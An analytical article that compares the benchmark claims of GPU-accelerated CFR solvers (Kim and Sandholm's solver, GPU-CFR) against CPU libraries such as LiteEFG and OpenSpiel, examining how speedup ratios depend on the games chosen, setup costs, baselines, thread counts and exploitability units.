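Kim and Sandholm's paper gives two different pairs of figures for its main GPU speedups. The introduction gives the figures in the table, but the results section gives about 27,000 times over Python and 4,100 times over C++. The detailed timings support the second pair. On the largest game, a version of Battleship, an iteration took 22 milliseconds on the GPU, 89.6 seconds in C++ and 590 seconds in Python.

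### How the two GPU solvers work

A GPU is fast when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once. A conventional CFR program walks through the game tree one position at a time, so it makes little use of this parallelism. Both GPU solvers instead process a whole level of the tree together.

Kim and Sandholm's solver builds a separate tree of decisions for each player and stores the links between neighbouring levels as a matrix. Multiplying by the matrix moves probabilities down a level or values up a level. The number of steps depends on the depth of the tree rather than the number of positions, so an iteration took 14 to 39 milliseconds on every game they tested, though the games ranged from 58 positions to more than 50 million.

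Before solving starts, GPU-CFR lays out the full game tree as flat lists and works out which entries each step will read and write. Every iteration then performs the same operations in the same order, so the GPU can record one iteration and replay it with a single command. On a small no-limit subgame that starts on the turn, an iteration consists of 87 GPU tasks, most lasting a few microseconds. The GPU was busy 32% of the time when the CPU issued these tasks one by one, and 94% of the time with replay.

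### One pair of solvers, many ratios

Li and Huang ran both GPU solvers on the same A100 with the same update rule, so neither the hardware nor the algorithm explains the difference in speed. Their data still support very different estimates of GPU-CFR's speedup.

| Game | What the clock measures | GPU-CFR's speed relative to Kim and Sandholm's solver |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | One iteration | 80 |
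| Eight games, median | One iteration | 44 |
| Turn subgame | One iteration | 30 |
| Turn subgame | Time to an exploitability of 0.056% of the pot | 18 |
| Turn subgame | Time to an exploitability of 0.37% of the pot | 3.8 |
| Turn subgame | 1,000 iterations, including GPU-CFR's setup | At least 2.4 |
| Libratus endgame | One iteration | 0.88 |
| Libratus endgame | 1,000 iterations, including setup | 1.35 |

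The "80x" in the paper's title comes from Kuhn poker, a three-card game so small that the GPU has almost nothing to compute. GPU-CFR takes 0.113 milliseconds per iteration, and Kim and Sandholm's older GPU solver takes 9.057. LiteEFG, a CPU library, takes 0.008 milliseconds on one thread, which makes it about 14 times as fast as GPU-CFR and over 1,000 times as fast as the older solver.

Time per iteration also leaves out fixed costs. The time to threshold, meaning the time a solver needs to reach a stated exploitability, is

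time to threshold = setup time + number of iterations × time per iteration

The fixed part matters most when the target is easy. Li and Huang set their thresholds at 10, 3 and 1.5 times the exploitability that Kim and Sandholm's solver reached in 30 seconds. The results below are for the turn subgame, which has a pot of 20 chips.

| Exploitability | GPU-CFR (seconds) | Kim and Sandholm's solver (seconds) | Ratio |
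|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0739 chips (0.37% of the pot) | 0.566 | 2.174 | 3.8 |
| 0.0222 chips (0.11%) | 0.801 | 7.710 | 9.6 |
| 0.0111 chips (0.056%) | 0.978 | 17.821 | 18.2 |

GPU-CFR spends about 0.3 seconds recording its first iteration, which is more than half of its time to the easiest threshold. Without those 0.3 seconds, the three ratios would be about 8, 15 and 26. Some of the remaining gap from 30 may arise because the researchers estimated these times by interpolating between exploitability measurements at six points from 0.1 to 30 seconds.

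These times leave out building the game and the solver, which takes GPU-CFR 4.2 seconds on the turn subgame, over ten times as long as 1,000 iterations. Including setup, GPU-CFR takes 4.9 seconds. Kim and Sandholm's solver takes 11.9 seconds for the iterations alone, so GPU-CFR is at least 2.4 times as fast overall. Whether setup should count depends on the use. GPU-CFR can keep the same tree while changing the payoffs and ranges, and it completed 100 solves this way in 44 seconds. A program that needs a new tree at every decision would have to repeat the setup each time.

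### Tree shape

Kim and Sandholm's solver was slightly faster on an endgame from the program Libratus that included every possible hand. This endgame has 96,159 information sets, close to the turn subgame's 83,040, but it has 36 million game states compared with 434,000 because each information set covers many more possible opponent hands.

GPU-CFR processes every state, so its time per iteration rose from 0.4 milliseconds on the turn subgame to 13.4 on the endgame. Kim and Sandholm's older solver works mainly on each player's own decisions and handles the payoffs with a matrix multiplication, and its time hardly changed, from 11.9 milliseconds to 11.8. GPU-CFR was still faster to set up on the endgame, taking 291 seconds to load and compile it, while the older solver took 399 seconds just to read the file.

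The number of information sets in a game depends on how they are defined. For Leduc hold'em, Li and Huang count 4,620, while Bowling and colleagues count 288. The larger figure includes finished hands and counts each situation from both players' points of view.

### Did GPUs lose to CPUs?

Li and Huang say in *GPU-CFR* that earlier GPU solvers had lost to optimised CPU code. Their own timings give a more mixed picture.

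| Game | GPU-CFR on an A100 | Kim and Sandholm's solver on an A100 | GPU-CFR's program on eight CPU threads | LiteEFG on one CPU thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.113 | 9.057 | 0.177 | 0.008 |
| Dark Hex | 0.174 | 11.691 | 0.243 | 0.065 |
| River subgame | 0.210 | 9.642 | 1.697 | 16.857 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.304 | 12.860 | 0.612 | 1.233 |
| Goofspiel | 0.245 | 13.180 | 0.765 | 3.375 |
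| Turn subgame | 0.397 | 11.893 | 5.360 | 102.160 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.556 | 16.545 | 4.378 | 102.880 |
| Battleship | 0.380 | 14.393 | 3.138 | 80.952 |

*Milliseconds per iteration.*

Kim and Sandholm's solver was faster than LiteEFG on four of the eight games, including the turn subgame, where it was faster by a factor of 8.6. On the Libratus endgame, it completed 200 iterations in 2.4 seconds, while LiteEFG took 46 minutes. Li and Huang describe LiteEFG as one of the fastest open-source CPU programs. The older GPU solver was slower than the eight-thread program on all eight games, by factors of 2.2 to 51, but the same paper introduced that program. The claim therefore doesn't hold for every CPU program that existed before September.

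The second and fourth columns of the table come closest to isolating the GPU's contribution, because both use the same representation of the game. The GPU is 1.4 to 13.5 times as fast as eight CPU threads, so most of the 80-fold and 30-fold gains over the older solver come from better software. Li and Huang also tested a further rewrite of the GPU code, which roughly halved the time on the turn subgame to 0.193 milliseconds. On the same A100, an iteration of the same algorithm on the same game can take 0.2 or 12 milliseconds, depending on the software.

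In May, Li and Huang had made the narrower claim that Kim and Sandholm's solver was much slower than PokerRL on a single CPU thread. They gave no timings comparing the two, and the main comparison in *GPU-CFR* leaves out PokerRL. The claim is plausible for poker because PokerRL processes all of a player's hands together, but no direct test supports it.

Poker-specific shortcuts can matter more than the choice of processor. Parallel CFR computes showdown values by sorting the hands, as the 2011 best-response method does. Using five CPU threads, Parallel CFR takes 47 milliseconds per iteration on a river tree with 1.08 billion states, or 23 million states per millisecond. GPU-CFR processes 2.7 million states per millisecond on the Libratus endgame. These speeds are only roughly comparable, because the trees differ and Parallel CFR also skips actions that appear poor. Still, GPU-CFR's lead over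 general-purpose solvers doesn't show that it would beat a good poker-specific one.

### Weak baselines

OpenSpiel's CFR code is a common reference, but Li and Huang note that its design favours readability and support for many games over speed. Kim and Sandholm acknowledge that comparing it with their GPU solver may not be entirely fair. Without parallel processing, their solver took 19.6 seconds per iteration on the largest Battleship game, which was 4.6 times as fast as OpenSpiel's C++ code. Parallel processing on the GPU sped it up by a further factor of about 890.

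The measured speedup depends as much on the choice of games as on the choice of baseline. Kim and Sandholm's solver was about 370 times slower than the C++ code on Kuhn poker and 1.9 times slower on Leduc, but 210 times faster on a Battleship game with 2.3 million positions and 4,100 times faster on one with 52 million. In *GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Kim (2024) tested an earlier version of the approach on 20 games, and its best result was 203.6 times the speed of the C++ code. Larger test games may account for much of the twentyfold growth in the best speedup over two years.

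A baseline can also be mislabeled. *LiteEFG* (2024) reports that 100,000 iterations of CFR+ on Leduc took about eight hours with OpenSpiel's C++ code and less than ten minutes with LiteEFG. Eight hours is 288 milliseconds per iteration, whereas Kim and Sandholm measured 13.4 milliseconds for ordinary CFR in C++ and 154 in Python. The command quoted in *LiteEFG* also names a Python module, so the comparison was probably with the Python code. LiteEFG is still fast, but the result exaggerates its advantage over C++.

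Speedup ratios from different papers don't combine well either. On Liar's Dice, OpenSpiel's Python code took almost the same time per iteration in both GPU papers, 1.53 and 1.54 seconds. Kim and Sandholm's solver took 38.6 milliseconds in their own tests and 16.5 in Li and Huang's, so it was about 40 times as fast as the Python code in one paper and 93 times as fast in the other. Differences in the GPU, the software version or the update order could explain the gap.

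### Thread counts

LiteEFG ran on one thread of a machine with 56 CPU cores, which partly explains why GPU-CFR was 258 times faster on the turn subgame. If LiteEFG could split its work perfectly across eight threads, GPU-CFR would be only about 32 times faster.

Real programs rarely scale that well. Parallel CFR needed 181 milliseconds for a flop iteration on one thread and 54 on five, a speed-up of 3.3. The five threads compete for the same memory, and the GPU part of the work doesn't get faster. Total processor time rose by 50%, from 181 to 272 milliseconds.

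### Iterations are not a common currency

Comparing solvers only by milliseconds per iteration can make the better method look worse. An iteration with alternating updates, in which the players update in turn, does about twice the work of one with simultaneous updates but usually makes more progress. LiteEFG's CFR+ with alternating updates took 1.28 to 1.47 times as long per iteration as its ordinary CFR with simultaneous updates, but on Liar's Dice it reached an exploitability about 150 times lower after 1,000 iterations.

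Comparing runtimes at equal exploitability reduces GPU-CFR's lead on the Libratus endgame. GPU-CFR completed 200 iterations 870 times as fast as LiteEFG, but LiteEFG used alternating updates and had an exploitability of 12.3 chips after those iterations, compared with 77.2 for GPU-CFR. GPU-CFR needed at most 1,000 iterations and 13.9 seconds to get below 12.3 chips, so its speedup at equal exploitability was at least 200-fold but probably well below 870-fold.

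The update rule can affect runtime far more than the hardware does. In *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) give the example of a player choosing among three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. CFR+ takes 471,407 iterations to settle on the best action, while a version that gives later iterations more weight takes 970. CFR+ is slow here because the first iteration's mistake is so large that the actions paying 0 and 1 look almost equally good.

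Numerical precision had little effect on speed in these tests. Double precision, which stores each number in twice as many bits as single precision, slowed GPU-CFR by 8% on the turn subgame and did not change the speed of Kim and Sandholm's solver on two games. Both programs spend most of their time on overheads rather than arithmetic. A solver limited by arithmetic or memory could slow down much more.

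GPU-CFR's time per iteration varied by about 1% across repeated runs, while OpenSpiel's varied by up to 45% on Kuhn poker. The exploitability a solver reaches can also vary between runs because of rounding differences on a GPU, and more precision and a longer run don't necessarily help. After 8,000 double-precision iterations of ordinary CFR on Leduc, the gap in exploitability between the best and worst runs was 149% of the median. So even when a single run gives a reliable speed, its time to reach an exploitability threshold may be unreliable.

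### Seven times lower exploitability

A result at equal time doesn't directly give a speed-up. Suppose two solvers run for the same time and one reaches a seventh of the other's exploitability. If exploitability falls in proportion to 1/t^p, where t is time, the slower solver needs

7^(1/p)

times as long to catch up. At the guaranteed rate for CFR, p is ½ and the answer is 49. If exploitability halves whenever time doubles, p is 1 and the answer is 7.

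The speed-up could be smaller still. On GPU-CFR's river subgame, exploitability fell 38-fold when the number of iterations rose eightfold, so p was about 1.75. At that rate, a sevenfold difference in exploitability corresponds to only a threefold difference in speed.

Parallel CFR's sevenfold result used two fast variants of CFR, so a speed-up of sevenfold or less is more plausible than 49-fold. The test covered one river tree with 93 betting positions, and Parallel CFR ran without its card grouping and pruning because PokerRL doesn't support them. Li and Huang don't say how many threads either program used in this test. If Parallel CFR used five and PokerRL used one, the extra threads alone could explain a speed-up of up to about threefold.

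### Chips, pots and milli-big-blinds

The turn subgame has no blinds, so its thresholds can be given in chips or as a share of the pot, but not in mbb.

The Libratus endgame allows a firmer conversion. Brown and Sandholm state that Libratus's subgames come from the usual research format, with a big blind of 100 chips. If the exported file keeps that scale, 100 chips equal 1,000 mbb. GPU-CFR's exploitability of 10.8 chips after 1,000 iterations is then

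1,000 × 10.8 ÷ 100 = 108 mbb

This is the loss each time play reaches the endgame. The loss per hand dealt is

loss per visit × probability of reaching the endgame

There are 22,100 possible flops, 49 turn cards and 48 river cards, which make about 52 million boards. Suppose the betting that leads to this endgame occurs in 1% of hands. The endgame then occurs about once in 5.2 billion hands and contributes only 0.00000002 mbb/h. If the solver were equally inaccurate on every board after the same betting, the total would be about 1 mbb/h.

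That is about the same as Cepheus's total exploitability, although 108 looks a hundred times worse. The calculation is rough, because a perfect exploiter would steer play towards the endgames where the strategy is weakest, so the 1% should be measured over hands against that exploiter rather than hands in ordinary play.

### Checking that the game is the same

Solvers often need different file formats, and a small conversion error can change the game. Li and Huang made such an error when they connected Kim and Sandholm's solver to their own game files. An early version of the conversion named each action after the position it led to. This gave the solver separate copies of the same action in situations the player can't tell apart, so the player had more strategies than the rules allow. In Kuhn poker, this error improved the apparent exploitability more than a hundredfold.

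They caught the error by comparing the solvers' estimates of the game's value, v. If a solver's strategies give the first player v₁ on average, then v₁ can differ from v by no more than the strategies' NashConv. For two solvers of the same game,

|v₁ − v₂| ≤ NashConv₁ + NashConv₂

If two solvers' values differ by more than the limit, they are solving different games or at least one contains an error. A smaller difference is reassuring but not conclusive. On the Libratus endgame after 200 iterations, the three solvers' values differed by at most 2.5 chips, while the tightest limit was 151.

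### Core-years, GPU-hours, dollars and energy

Bowling and colleagues reported the computation used for Cepheus in core-years, while Moravčík and colleagues reported DeepStack's partly in GPU time. Such figures can't be reliably converted to a single unit because there is no fixed ratio between the speed of a GPU and that of a CPU core. If we assume that CPU speed rises in proportion to the number of threads, the timings above show that an A100 running GPU-CFR matched about 11 CPU threads on Dark Hex and 108 on the turn subgame. The same GPU running Kim and Sandholm's solver matched fewer than four threads on the turn subgame.

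Core-years also don't measure memory or communication. Li and Huang conclude that solves that once needed a cluster can now run on one GPU, but that can't include Cepheus, whose data would fill the memory of about 150 of the A100s they used, even when compressed. Kim and Sandholm are more cautious and say that their method doesn't necessarily increase the size of game that can be solved.

The dollar cost and energy use of a run each need their own measurement. The dollar cost depends on the date, the supplier and whether the user rents or owns the machine. Energy use depends on how much power the machine draws during the run. Multiplying the GPU's rated power by the running time could greatly overstate the energy used, because even when GPU-CFR kept the A100 busy 94% of the time, it used only about 5% of the chip's arithmetic capacity and 17% of its memory bandwidth.

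### What a fair comparison should report

Readers need enough detail to repeat a timing and to see whether it applies to their own problem:

- the exact game, including the board, ranges, stacks and permitted bets, with the numbers of states and information sets
- the target exploitability, its unit, the pot and big blind, and whether the figure is NashConv or half of it
- the update rule and order, the averaging method and the numerical precision
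- the processor, the number of threads and the software versions
- the setup time, and which parts of it the clock includes
- the number of runs and the spread of their results
- the strongest available baseline, which for a poker solver should include a poker-specific program

GPU-CFR solved the turn subgame, which has a 20-chip pot, to an exploitability of 0.0111 chips in a median of 0.978 seconds over ten runs on one A100 (95% interval 0.976 to 0.983 seconds). Exploitability here is half of NashConv. The solver used CFR+ with simultaneous updates, linear averaging and single precision. The time includes about 0.3 seconds for recording the first iteration, but not the 4.2 seconds for building the game and the solver. Kim and Sandholm's solver, running the same algorithm on the same GPU, took 17.8 seconds after its own setup.
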